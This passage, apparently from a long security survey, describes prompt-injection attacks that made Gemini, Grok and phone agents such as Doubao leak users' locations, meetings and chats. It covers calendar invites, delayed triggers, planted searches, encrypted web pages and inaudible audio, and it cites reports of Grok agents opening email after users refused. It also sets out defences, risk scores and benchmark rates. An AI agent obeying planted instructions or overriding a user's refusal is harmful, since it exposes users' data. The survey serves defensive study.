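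Nassi and colleagues also used the browser to steal the calendar's contents. Two invitations together made Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the day's events and then open that address, which sent six titles to the researchers' server. The amount of movement data in such a request depends on how the victim labels appointments, because a title may name a clinic or an airport or be as general as "weekly review".

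### Why the delay worked

Google built Gemini so that only the orchestrator, the central model that plans the tasks, can launch agents. Each agent keeps its context private and passes only its output to the orchestrator. A poisoned calendar entry should therefore not be able to make the calendar agent start the agent that controls the phone.

However, the calendar agent's output is text, and an answer about the user's schedule has to include event titles. The attacker's instructions reached the orchestrator in those titles, through the only channel the design left open. The orchestrator then launched the phone agent itself, which the rule allowed.

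Waiting for a later message also got past a different safeguard. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found this safeguard in November 2023 while testing Bard, as Gemini was then called. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* reports that after the assistant read untrusted material, such as a stranger's email, it would still call its flight and hotel tools but not the tool that reads the user's own mail and documents. This block lasted for only one turn of the conversation. Rehberger wrote an email whose instructions took effect with the user's next message, and Gemini then found a document in the user's Google Drive and printed its text in the chat.

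By the next turn, the most recent message comes from the user, who has the authority to request almost anything, and the planted text has already told Gemini to treat that message as a request for the attacker's action. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger used this to store false facts in Gemini's long-term memory. A document made Gemini end its summary by offering to tell the user more. The trigger words for saving the false facts included "yes", "sure" and "no", so even declining the offer would have set off the attack.

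Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, and Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. By the time Nassi and colleagues contacted Google, the company had known about delayed triggering for about fifteen months. Rehberger had recommended that Gemini should ask the user to confirm every sensitive action after untrusted text enters the conversation.

The location attack worked only on Android because it depended on the assistant's ability to open other apps, which requires permissions from the operating system. But the injection itself could reach other products through calendar, email or document titles. Nassi and colleagues list Gemini's website, its Android and iPhone apps, and Google Assistant. An iPhone user's conversation could contain the same planted text, but it could not make Gemini open the browser.

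### How much an IP address reveals

Geolocation services estimate where an IP address is by combining records of which company holds each block of addresses with other clues, such as network measurements. For a home broadband connection, the estimate may give the right city and sometimes the right district, but it can also give the provider's office or a neighbouring town. Phones on mobile data are harder to locate because many customers may share one address, and the estimate may show where the operator's network joins the internet, which can be in a different city. A VPN can also make the estimate wrong.

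Nassi and colleagues describe the result as the user's "neighborhood or town" and don't say how far their estimate was from the phone's true position. Such a result might show that an employee who called in sick is in another city, but it would not reveal a street address. The researchers used only the IP address. A website can also request precise coordinates from a phone's browser, but the browser asks the user for permission first.

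Each visit also reveals the victim's location at only one moment. To build a record of someone's movements, an attacker would have to trigger the attack repeatedly, and each time the victim might notice a browser window opening for no apparent reason.

### Scoring the risk

Nassi and colleagues judged how serious the attacks were using a risk method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored six factors from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks, and took the average as the likelihood. They then scored the attacks again, assuming Google had adopted the protections they propose. The table gives both sets of scores for the location attack.

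| Factor | What the attack required in early 2025 | Score | Score with the proposed protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or smartphone | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | The skills of a computer science graduate | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | None in particular: it could be launched at any time | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | 3 | 0 |
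| User interaction | Something users do often, such as asking about meetings | 2 | 2 |

The first set gives

$$L = \frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5,$$

and the method calls any average of 2.4 or more "very likely".

The score for knowledge is debatable. Under the method, the score is 3 if the attacker can find the necessary information on the internet, as with many people's email addresses. The paper's summary table appears to use a 3, although its text describes a 2. A score of 3 would make the average 2.67, which is still "very likely".

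The impact of an attack is the highest of its four ratings for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Finding the user's neighbourhood or town is rated "moderate" for privacy and no higher for the other three, so its impact is "moderate". A grid combines this with the attack's likelihood, "very likely", to give a risk of "High".

This result doesn't depend on the exact scores. The grid also gives "High" for a moderate impact that is only "likely", and the "likely" band starts at 1.8. The six scores add up to 15, and the total would have to fall to 10 before the risk dropped to "Medium".

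The word "likely" is misleading, though, and "practicality", the paper's other name for this score, is better. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini follows the planted instructions, so an attack that works once in fifty attempts gets the same score as one that always works. The factors also don't count how many people use Android.

Another weakness is that the impact rating is the same for every victim. Letting a stranger learn which town they are in is a moderate intrusion for most people, but it could be the most dangerous information on the phone of someone hiding from a violent partner. If the impact were rated "severe" for that person, the grid would give "Very high".

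The researchers rated fourteen threats in this way, including streaming video of the user through Zoom and opening the windows in a smart home. They reported that 73% of the threats had a risk of "High" or above, but their own list has ten such threats, which is 71%.

#### The estimate of remaining risk

The proposed protections combine fixed rules with extra checks. Gemini would keep each agent's context separate and look for the special character that calls an agent. It would ask the user before running several tools in a row or acting on outside material. It would also generate its response twice, with and without the outside material, and if the two responses differed, ask the user to confirm.

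Nassi and colleagues judge that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and several months of work. The average falls to $7/6 \approx 1.17$, or "unlikely", and the risk of the location attack falls from "High" to "Low".

That estimate is much less reliable than the first one. The "unlikely" band ends at 1.2, so one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and the risk to "Medium". The researchers also assigned the new scores by judgement, without building the protections and attacking them. According to the paper, when the invitation attack succeeded, Gemini already kept its agents' contexts separate and stopped agents from launching each other, so most of the improvement would have to come from the other measures.

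### Instructions planted in search history

Tenable's first finding concerned a version of Gemini that used a person's past Google searches to personalise its answers. *Gemini Search Personalization Model* describes how a malicious website could add searches to that history. A script on the page made the visitor's browser submit the attacker's queries, and Google recorded them as if the visitor had typed them. When the visitor later used Gemini, the model read these queries along with the genuine ones and followed the instructions they contained.

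In Tenable's demonstration, the planted queries told Gemini to respond to a greeting with a link. Gemini put the user's saved information, which could include their location, into the link's address. If the user clicked the link, the information went to the attacker's server. Tenable's *The Trifecta* explains that Gemini did not process queries that were too long or contained certain characters, so the researchers split the instructions across several searches.

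This attack is hard to stop with defences that rely on where text came from. An assistant could in principle treat text in a calendar invitation with suspicion because of who sent it, but a person's search history looks like their own words. Labelling each passage with its source would not have helped, because Google's record of the source was already wrong when Gemini read it.

Tenable rated the flaw as medium severity. It reported the flaw to Google on 4 April 2025, and Google paid a reward six days later. In July, Google twice asked Tenable to delay publication. On 25 July, 112 days after the report, Google described the fix. It had rolled back the vulnerable model and was still strengthening the personalisation features.

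### Location inside a web request

The second finding needed no click. Earlier attacks on chatbots had often moved data out through an image or a link. The attacker got the model to include an image stored on the attacker's server, with private data written into the image's address, and the user's browser sent the data when it tried to load the picture. By the spring of 2025, Google had largely closed these routes. According to Tenable, Gemini no longer displayed such images, and it redirected links through a Google address. (The clickable link in the search-history attack evidently got through anyway, and Tenable doesn't explain why.)

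Tenable therefore looked for a way to extract data that did not depend on what Gemini displayed. Gemini had a browsing tool that could fetch and summarise a web page. To fetch a page, the tool sends the page's address to the site, and an address can contain almost any text. The site's owner can therefore read data in the address as soon as the request arrives, whatever Gemini later shows the user.

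When the researchers instructed Gemini in plain language to send the saved information to an outside site, it refused because the request looked suspicious. Gemini's "Show thinking" feature, which displays the model's working, revealed the format Gemini used internally to call the browsing tool, so the researchers rewrote their request in that format. Gemini then inserted the saved information into the site's address and fetched the page without asking for confirmation. This fits the evidence that a passage's style largely determines how much authority models give it.

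Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* rates this flaw as high severity. The researchers found their mock victim's data in the request their server received, but their published test prompt covers only the last stage of an attack. To use it against someone else, an attacker would also have to get the instructions into that person's conversation, for example through a web page or the planted searches.

This attack would usually steal a different kind of location from the calendar attack. Tenable's sample request contains a name and a city because those were among the saved details, and a saved city may be years out of date. The request's IP address would be of little use to the attacker, because the request presumably comes from Google's servers rather than the user's phone.

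Tenable reported the browsing flaw on 16 April 2025. Google rated it severity S2 on 5 June and announced a fix on 18 June, and Tenable confirmed the next day that the attack no longer worked. Google says Gemini now prevents indirect injections from sending data out through browsing. Tenable also found a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, a tool for managing cloud services, that did not involve users' locations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* reported that Google fixed that flaw too.

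### Google's layered defence

Nassi and colleagues sent Google their report and videos on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the researchers online on 6 March. It described its defences publicly on 13 June. On 26 June it asked the researchers to include a statement in their paper, which they published in August.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks so that it would ignore instructions in outside material. It also describes five further layers of defense around the model.

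The first layer consists of classifiers, separate models that scan emails and files for malicious instructions. Depending on what they find, Gemini blocks the answer, leaves out the harmful material or answers normally. Google was still rolling out the classifiers in June. The second layer, which Google calls "security thought reinforcement", adds reminders around the outside content for the model to keep to the user's task and ignore any other instructions.

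The third layer stops Gemini from displaying images from external web addresses and removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service classifies as unsafe. In the fourth, Gemini prompts the user to confirm risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. Finally, Gemini notifies users when it has stopped an attack and links to a help page about it.

User confirmation seems the most useful of these defences against the calendar attack. A classifier has to recognise the attacker's wording, which the attacker can change. Safe Browsing helps if Google has reason to distrust the site, but a new website that only records visitors' IP addresses may not look dangerous. A question such as "Open this website?" works however the attacker phrased the instructions, if users read it. The question also has to name the action, because delayed triggering exploits replies that users gave to a different question.

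Nassi and colleagues write that these measures either did not work or were not yet in place at the time of their study. In a statement included in the paper, Google says it has since extended confirmations to actions that involve Workspace data, several apps or the control of devices, and has improved its classifiers and its detection of suspicious addresses. Google calls the attacks "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had filmed them on a live product and Google says it had to fix the problem.

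Google checked the new defences by rerunning the researchers' prompts and many variations, but the statement includes no success rates. Passing this test doesn't mean Gemini would resist an attacker who studies the new defences. In Google DeepMind's own tests on Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks raised the success rate in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek.

In August 2025, the month the invitation paper came out, Yair's employer SafeBreach told Google about a new method that used phone notifications to bypass the repaired system's safeguard against delayed triggering. The notifications could come from ordinary messaging apps, including WhatsApp and Slack, according to Fadilpašić's TechRadar article *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (2026). Google responded by improving its classifiers in mid-November, according to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”*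 (2026). The known consequences were changes to contacts and control of home devices, not the theft of location data. But the case casts some doubt on Nassi and colleagues' estimate that a bypass would take months of expert work, even though they had assumed a different set of defences from Google's.

The invitation paper had already warned that assistants which summarise notifications automatically would allow attacks that require no action from the user. It also described an untargeted attack that the researchers did not test. An attacker could create a false restaurant listing on Google Maps with instructions in its name, which would enter Gemini's context when any user asked for places to eat nearby.

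### Private meetings copied into a new event

In January 2026, the security company Miggo published another attack that began with a calendar invitation. This one exposed where people would be. Google had fixed the flaw by the time SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported it on 19 January.

The attacker put the instructions in the event's description, in wording that could pass for a normal request. When the victim asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini read the description along with the other entries. It then created a new calendar event containing a summary of the victim's meetings, including private ones. The victim saw only a harmless answer. In some companies' calendar configurations, the attacker could read the summary in the new event.

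Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) reports that the summary contained meeting titles, times and attendees. Its example of an instruction an attacker might use also tells Gemini to list meeting locations. Even an entry that lists no location may name a person whose office is easy to look up.

The attack needed no outside website or delayed trigger. The data stayed in Google Calendar, so checks on links and web requests had nothing to examine. Miggo also argued that simple pattern-matching could not catch the instructions, because users make similar requests themselves. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo as calling the text "syntactically innocuous" but "semantically harmful" once Gemini acted on it with its tools.

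A rule about actions would have been more likely to stop the attack. Gemini could ask for confirmation only when it is about to copy private entries into an event that other people can see, or when it has just read text from someone outside the user's contacts. Asking every time it creates an event would annoy users, because the task is routine. Ordinary software can check both conditions without interpreting the attacker's wording.

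Google has moved partly in this direction. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central "policy engine" that controls when Gemini asks for confirmation, how it handles web addresses and which tools it may use one after another. Google's engineers can change these rules through a settings update, which is faster than retraining a classifier. The company also generates variations of each newly discovered attack and uses them to retrain its classifiers and the model. Gavish, who works on Google's AI security team, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on." He reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but doesn't give the rate.

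Users can reduce their exposure in the meantime. Malwarebytes advises them to stop Google Calendar from adding invitations automatically where they can, and to keep sensitive details out of titles and descriptions. Nassi and colleagues suggest disconnecting any apps that Gemini doesn't need. Turning off automatic invitations is only a small inconvenience, since users still get the invitations by email. The other two measures make the assistant less useful. For example, Gemini can't remind users where a meeting is if the calendar doesn't include the location.

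## xAI's Grok: from image links in 2024 to encrypted web pages in 2026

Google fixed the flaws researchers reported in Gemini, but xAI has been much less responsive. In late 2024 it dismissed a demonstration that Grok could leak its users' names and countries. In August 2026 another team published a new way to steal such data. The attack still worked then, eleven weeks after the team had reported it to xAI.

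### Instructions aimed at one country

In December 2024, Rehberger, who had earlier found the delayed triggers in Gemini, published *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a review of the version of Grok built into X, formerly Twitter. He could easily read Grok's system prompt because xAI made little attempt to hide it. He approved of this and thinks all vendors should publish their system prompts. The prompt changed often during his tests, and towards the end xAI added the user's name, X handle and country to it.

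An attacker can use these details to target instructions at particular users. Rehberger demonstrated this with a PDF about Albert Einstein. For a user the PDF's instructions didn't target, Grok would correctly give Einstein's birthplace as Ulm. For Rehberger, it said Seattle and added that Einstein thought the Earth was flat. Grok ignored the file's instructions for Elon Musk and for users in Canada because they didn't apply to Rehberger. Willison's short commentary, also titled *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, called the personal details in the prompt an "interesting new twist".

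This kind of targeting uses people's location without revealing it to anyone, and the attacker doesn't learn who read the document. The attacker names a country in the planted text, and Grok compares it with the country in its own system prompt. Readers in any other country, including a security team checking the file, would see a normal summary.

Rehberger's successful demonstration used a name. For countries, he showed only that Grok skipped the Canadian instruction, but a matching country would probably work the same way as a matching name. If an operator put the user's city in the prompt, as Snap did, an attacker could target people more precisely.

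### Images that sent data out

In X's iPhone app, Grok could display images from any server. This made it vulnerable to attacks that write private data into an image's address. Google had largely blocked such attacks in Gemini by the spring of 2025.

Rehberger put the instructions in an image and asked Grok to analyse it. In his first version, his server received text from the conversation. After xAI expanded the system prompt, an attacker could expect to get at least the user's name, handle and country, even if the user had typed nothing private. The server also received the phone's IP address, because the phone loaded the linked image directly. The IP address could reveal more about the user's location than the system prompt did.

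Rehberger warned that an attacker could collect data from many people by posting an image that went viral. He also tried and failed to start Grok's image generator with planted text. He called this good news and hoped it would stay that way once Grok had more powerful tools.

xAI at first said it could not reproduce the leak. A few weeks later the original demonstration stopped working, and Rehberger found a way around whatever had changed. Three volunteers then reproduced the new version at the first attempt. xAI replied that the flaw had no practical impact and closed all of his reports as "Informational".

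A day or two after the post attracted attention, xAI made a change that kept the chat history and username out of the first image address. Grok still loaded images from outside servers, so Rehberger thought data might leak later in the conversation. In January 2025, xAI released a separate Grok app for the iPhone with the same weakness. Grok's web version had never had it, and Rehberger thought xAI could easily fix the app by restricting which servers it may contact.

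Planted text also became easier to deliver. Willison (2025) observed in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* that the new model on X apparently searched other people's posts for every answer. Fabian Stelzer had shown that if someone published a post containing instructions and an unusual keyword, Grok would follow the instructions whenever any user mentioned that keyword. His example only produced a haiku praising an AI product, but the same method could deliver a stranger's instructions to people who had not opened a file or asked about a post.

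### A summary request that leaked a conversation

By the summer of 2026, Grok's web version could open pages and run code. On 20 August 2026, the security company Adversa AI published *Zero-click Grok data theft*, which describes an attack that uses both abilities. The company calls the attack Cryptographic Context Injection.

The attack starts when a user asks Grok to summarise a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains encrypted text, the key to it and a request to decrypt it. Grok decrypts the text in its code runtime, an isolated environment where it can run programs. It then follows the instructions in the decrypted text and collects the user's name, coarse location, subscription tier and all the prompts the user has typed in that conversation. Grok writes this data into a web address and opens the address, which sends the data to the attacker's server.

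Adversa calls this "zero-click" because Grok asked for no confirmation and displayed no warning, but the user still has to send Grok to the page. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) suggests that an attacker could talk the victim into doing so.

Adversa doesn't say how precise the stolen location was. As with Gemini's browsing tool, the request's IP address would probably be little use to the attacker. The prompts may well reveal more than the location field. If a user has asked Grok for the quickest way home from work, or for a restaurant near next week's hotel, the attacker gets that movement data word for word.

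### Why the filter missed the instructions

Grok's input filter scans text but doesn't run code. The page contained everything needed to decrypt the instructions, but the filter processed them only as meaningless characters and let them through. In *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, Arntz (2026) compares this to hiding instructions in a language the security system can't understand.

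Older attacks used simpler disguises, such as the Base64 encoding that worked on GPT-4 in 2023. A model can decode Base64 without help, but it has to run a program to undo strong encryption. The readable instructions first appear in that program's output, after the filter has run. Adversa concedes that a weaker disguise might also have got past Grok's filter, and that a model can always decline to run the code.

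Adversa argues that decryption also changed how Grok treated the text. It says a model acts on its runtime's output much as a program acts on its own internal state, which gives the attacker's words more credibility than they would have had on the page. Under the ranking that AI vendors publish, tool output has no authority, so Grok should have given the decrypted text no more weight than anything else on a stranger's website.

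The explanation is plausible, since Ye and colleagues found that models often assign authority to a passage based on its style rather than its label. But Adversa published no comparison in which Grok received the same instructions as plain text, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success came from misplaced trust in the runtime and how much from getting past the filter.

Rony Utevsky, Adversa's lead researcher, thinks the problem goes beyond encryption. He told The Register (*Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*) that filters inspect one piece of text at a time, while an agent acts on whatever its programs assemble from many pieces, each of which could be harmless alone. Adversa has not demonstrated an attack assembled this way.

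### Nothing checked the outgoing request

After Grok accepted the instructions, the attacker still needed a way to send the data out. Adversa found that text from an outside page could make Grok call its browsing tool and put private details from the session in the address. Adversa saw no sign that the software tracked where the contents of the address came from. Tenable had exploited a similar gap in Gemini's browsing tool in 2025.

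This failure was unrelated to encryption. If xAI had scanned the runtime's output, the filter could have read the instructions, but an attacker could have kept rewording them until they passed. A control on outgoing requests doesn't depend on the wording. Adversa recommends asking the user before an agent contacts a new site and showing the complete address, including the real values. A user who saw their own name and city in the address would have good reason to refuse.

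Adversa likens the attack to SQL injection, a comparison that David C of the National Cyber Security Centre had warned against. Adversa and David C still agree in practice more than the analogy suggests, because all the controls Adversa recommends are in the software around the model.

Those recommendations also suit Adversa's business, since the company sells a security platform for AI agents. Adversa reports in its post that the platform stopped the attack, but that test used a coding agent, not Grok. The company has withheld the attack text to prevent abuse, which also makes its results hard for outsiders to check, and the press coverage relies on its account. The basic finding is still credible, because Adversa published a video of the theft and the data left by a route similar to one that Google confirmed and closed in Gemini.

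### The attack's unknown success rate

In its post, Adversa gives no success rate for the attack on Grok, saying only that it could still reproduce the theft on 19 August.

A count from a small test would settle less than it might seem to. To take an invented example, suppose that 8 of 20 attempts had succeeded. With $\hat p = 0.4$ for the observed rate, $n = 20$ for the number of attempts and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, would be

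$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.22 \text{ to } 0.61.$$

The true rate could then plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Even 20% would be high for an attack that a website's owner can aim at every visitor who uses Grok.

A sample of that size would also be too small for most comparisons. If xAI changed something and four of twenty new attempts succeeded, the interval would be 8% to 42%. That overlaps the first interval, so the drop could easily be chance. Rehberger's test of the image leak had only three volunteers. All three succeeded, which gives an interval of 44% to 100%.

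The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which may not be true for a product that changes as often as Grok. According to 钛媒体's *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了*, xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, between Adversa's first report and its last check. A rate measured over the whole summer could therefore combine results from two models.

### Eleven weeks and no fix

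Adversa reported the attack on 3 June 2026, directly to xAI and through its bug bounty programme on HackerOne. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa followed up on 4 and 10 August and got no answer. It confirmed on 19 August that the attack still worked and published the next day, 78 days after the first report.

The delay alone was not unusual. Google took even longer to describe its fix for the search-history flaw in Gemini, but it was in contact with Tenable during that time. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI earlier in 2026, did not respond to The Register either.

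xAI does not appear to have announced a fix or commented on the attack since then. Its handling of a later report suggests that the silence was not a single oversight. קאהאן (2026), in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים*, describes a separate flaw in Grok Bot, a service whose agents carry out continuing tasks for a user on a cloud computer. The security company Profero found that one injected command could give an attacker control of the whole server, and from there access to connected services such as email and the calendar. Profero reported this on 24 August. More than 75 days and 240 version updates later, the flaw was still open and Profero had received no substantive reply. (By then Grok's maker had a new name, SpaceXSI, which Dent (2026) uses in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*.)

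Kahan also reports on research into Grok agents that tried to open users' email and calendars after the users had refused. Adversa advises that agents ask before risky actions, but a confirmation request protects the user only if software outside the model enforces the answer.

### Why the theft did not carry over to Gemini

Adversa also used encrypted text against Gemini, but as a jailbreak, with the user as the attacker. The decrypted text looked like the result of a program Gemini had just run, and it led the model to write instructions for an incendiary weapon. Gemini then encrypted its answer, so an output filter couldn't read it either.

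A modified version of the attack extracted Gemini's system prompt, including the instruction not to disclose it. Adversa AI considers the text genuine because repeated extractions matched one another and copies that other researchers had published. The company did not report these findings to Google, whose vulnerability disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the attack succeeded much less often, and Adversa can't tell whether Google changed its filters, its model or both.

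None of this gave the attacker another person's data. Utevsky told The Register that the Grok attack doesn't work on Gemini because Gemini's Python environment can't access outside websites. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Grok attack sent the data out through the browsing tool, not Python. Gemini has a browsing tool too, but Google says it closed that route after Tenable's report, which is probably the other reason the theft failed.

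## Phone agents that send a live location: the Doubao smartphone and on-screen text

The attacks on Gemini and Grok mostly took data that the assistant already had or could look up, such as a saved city or a list of meetings. An agent that operates the whole phone can also reveal the phone's live location. In July, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Piggybacking on Perception* that they had made a commercial phone share its user's live location with an attacker. They sent the instructions to the phone as sound, mixed with the user's speech.

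### How a phone agent works

The phone ran an assistant built on Doubao, an AI model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. According to Scientific American, Doubao is the most popular chatbot in China, and on a phone it runs at the operating-system level, where it can see the screen and use apps. ByteDance released a preview of the phone assistant in December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a ZTE handset.

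A phone agent works in a loop. It takes the user's request, reads the current screen and asks a model what to do next. The software then taps a button, types some text or calls an app directly, and the agent reads the screen that results. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Probe*, write a complete run as

$$\tau = \langle s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T \rangle,$$

where $s_t$ is the screen at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the agent chooses after seeing it. An attacker who changes a single screen $s_k$ may change the action $a_k$, and with it every later screen. The tasks in the collection Jin and colleagues drew on take 27.8 steps on average, so an agent may read a good deal of other people's text while it carries out one request.

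A phone agent can share the user's location without the coordinates entering the model's context. It can open a map app that already has location access, tap the share button, and text the resulting link to someone.

Live sharing also reveals more than the calendar attack on Gemini, which gave one rough location estimate per visit to the attacker's website. The recipient of a live link can follow the phone for as long as sharing stays on, so one successful attack can produce movement data.

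### The Doubao case

In the demonstration, the user asked Doubao for the weather and a travel route. At the same time, the researchers played a spoken instruction to turn on live location sharing in Baidu Maps, a Chinese map app, and text the link. Doubao opened Baidu Maps, joined a location-sharing session and sent the link to the attacker's phone. The attacker had no access to the phone, the model or its system prompt.

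This works because the microphone picks up surrounding sounds, and the model can understand some that the user can't. Some of the sounds Liu and colleagues used were too high-pitched for people to hear, but a microphone's hardware can turn such sounds into a signal that the model interprets as speech. Others resembled background noise or were speech in a dialect or foreign language that the user might not understand. The researchers also worded the instruction like a notice that the task had changed, so that the model would prioritize it over the user's request.

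The paper doesn't report how many attempts the location attack took. The closest figure to a success rate comes from a separate experiment, in which 20 volunteers from the researchers' laboratory asked a real Doubao phone for the weather and a route while the researchers played various hidden commands. With inaudible commands, the phone carried out the attacker's request in about 60% of trials, and few volunteers noticed anything. The researchers used only harmless commands, so this figure doesn't measure how often the phone would reveal its location. Playing the inaudible commands also required special equipment, including an ultrasonic loudspeaker.

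Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the Doubao team before publication but don't claim that ByteDance confirmed or fixed the problem. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reports that ByteDance later released a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test of the same attack on that version.

### What the 69% figure measures

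To compare models, Liu and colleagues built AudioAgentSecurity, a benchmark of 2,160 attack recordings made with ten methods and covering eight scenarios, including navigation, finance and smart homes. They tested eleven agents, each built on a different model, by playing a malicious instruction over an ordinary request. A separate model judged whether each agent had followed the malicious instruction, based on the agent's reply and tool calls.

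The agent using a preview of Gemini 3 Pro did so in 69.10% of trials, averaged over the ten methods. This was the highest rate among the eleven agents, which averaged 49.37% overall. Success varied even more by method. Averaged over all the agents, it ranged from 5.77% for whispered instructions to 81.55% for one of the inaudible methods.

The agents' tools in this test were simulated, and Liu and colleagues warn that a simulated tool call doesn't prove that a real product would carry out the same risky action. The 69.10% therefore measures decisions to act for the attacker, which go further than a hijacked plan but are not completed actions on a phone.

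Following the attacker less often doesn't necessarily make a model safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so least often, in 26.95% of trials, but it may have failed to understand many of the attacker's instructions. When there was no attack, it completed only 42.00% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.00% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Under attack, Gemini 3 Pro still completed the user's request in 41.00% of trials. If the 69.10% attack success rate covers the same trials, the model must have completed both the user's request and the attacker's in at least 10.10% of them ($69.10 + 41.00 - 100 = 10.10$). Users who get the forecast they asked for have little reason to suspect an attack.

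### Checking who gave the instruction

Liu and colleagues also built a defence that looks for a second speaker. It splits the recording into a main voice and whatever else it can separate out, then applies three tests to the second track. It blocks the request if

$$r > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\mathbf{e}_1, \mathbf{e}_2) < \tau(r) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{the second track contains a meaningful instruction.}$$

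Here $r$ is the loudness of the second track relative to the first, and the defence ignores the second track when $r$ is below $\delta$. The vectors $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$ are numerical summaries of the two voices, and a low cosine between them means the voices differ. The threshold $\tau$ depends on loudness because faint voices are harder to compare. Users don't have to record their voice in advance.

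The defence detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the method. In the benchmark, it reduced the average success rate over the ten methods from 49.4% to 13.9%, with simulated actions still counted. The most effective inaudible method still succeeded 34% of the time. The defence is also less reliable if the attacker plays a recording of the user or clones the user's voice, because the two tracks then seem to come from the same person.

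False alarms are a bigger obstacle to everyday use. The researchers mixed ordinary requests with recorded background noise and tried 200 in each setting. The defence wrongly flagged none of them in a station and three in a park, but 28 in a cafeteria (14%) and 70 in an office meeting (35%). Attacks are presumably rare, so most warnings in a meeting would be false. To take an invented example, if one request in a thousand were under attack and the defence caught 96% of attacks, the share of warnings that were real would be

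$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.96}{0.001 \times 0.96 + 0.999 \times 0.35} \approx 0.27\%,$$

or about one in 365. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious request, but people who see hundreds of false warnings may well stop reading them.

### Instructions in on-screen text

Text is easier to plant than sound because an attacker doesn't have to be near the phone. In *Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2025) put malicious instructions in three of their own Android apps. The apps displayed the instructions only while an agent was operating them, so a person would normally see nothing unusual. They detected agents by their simulated taps, which lack the pressure and contact area of a finger.

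In one test, the user asked the agent to message a contact. Planted text in the app said that the user had cancelled this task and told the agent to send "the current location" to a different contact. An agent using GPT-4o planned to find that contact, type the location and send it. The planted text already contained the street address, so the agent didn't need to look up the phone's location. The test shows that an agent may send a location message on an attacker's instructions, but it doesn't show an attacker stealing the phone's location.

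In *Not an A11y* (August 2026), Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues studied a different source of text, the accessibility tree. This is a structured description of the screen that Android gives to apps such as screen readers for blind people. Many phone agents rely on it because it is cheaper and more reliable than interpreting a screenshot, but it can include text that isn't visible. The researchers planted instructions in that hidden text and in eight other places, including web pages, calendar entries and contact notes.

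Most of these instructions were to open the phone's settings, find the software build number and include it in the answer. A build number is harmless, but to get it the agent must leave its task and fetch a real value from elsewhere on the phone, much as it would for a position. The attack counted as a success once the number appeared in the agent's responses or logs, even if no attacker received it. Of these three studies, only the Doubao study shows an agent both obtaining a live position and sending it to someone.

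### Hijacked plans and completed actions

Both studies of on-screen text recorded whether the agent adopted the attacker's goal in its reasoning (a hijacked plan) and whether it achieved that goal (a complete action). Deivasigamani and colleagues also counted the runs in which the agent took at least one step towards the goal. In the table, the Mobile-Agent-E results come from Ding and colleagues' 40 test cases, and the MobileRun and Mobile-Use results come from 420 runs by Deivasigamani and colleagues.

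| Agent software and model | Hijacked plan | At least one unauthorised step | Completed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-E, Gemini 2.0 Pro | 95.0% | not measured | 82.5% |
| Mobile-Agent-E, GPT-4o | 82.5% | not measured | 75.0% |
| Mobile-Agent-E, LLaVA-OneVision | 52.5% | not measured | 40.0% |
| Mobile-Agent-E, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | not measured | 25.0% |
| Mobile-Agent-E, DeepSeek-VL2 | 87.5% | not measured | 25.0% |
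| Mobile-Agent-E, Qwen-VL-Max | 95.0% | not measured | 5.0% |
| MobileRun, Gemma 4 31B | 92.2% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| MobileRun, Qwen 3.6 35B | 57.8% | 56.1% | 54.4% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 31B | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen 3.6 35B | 32.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |

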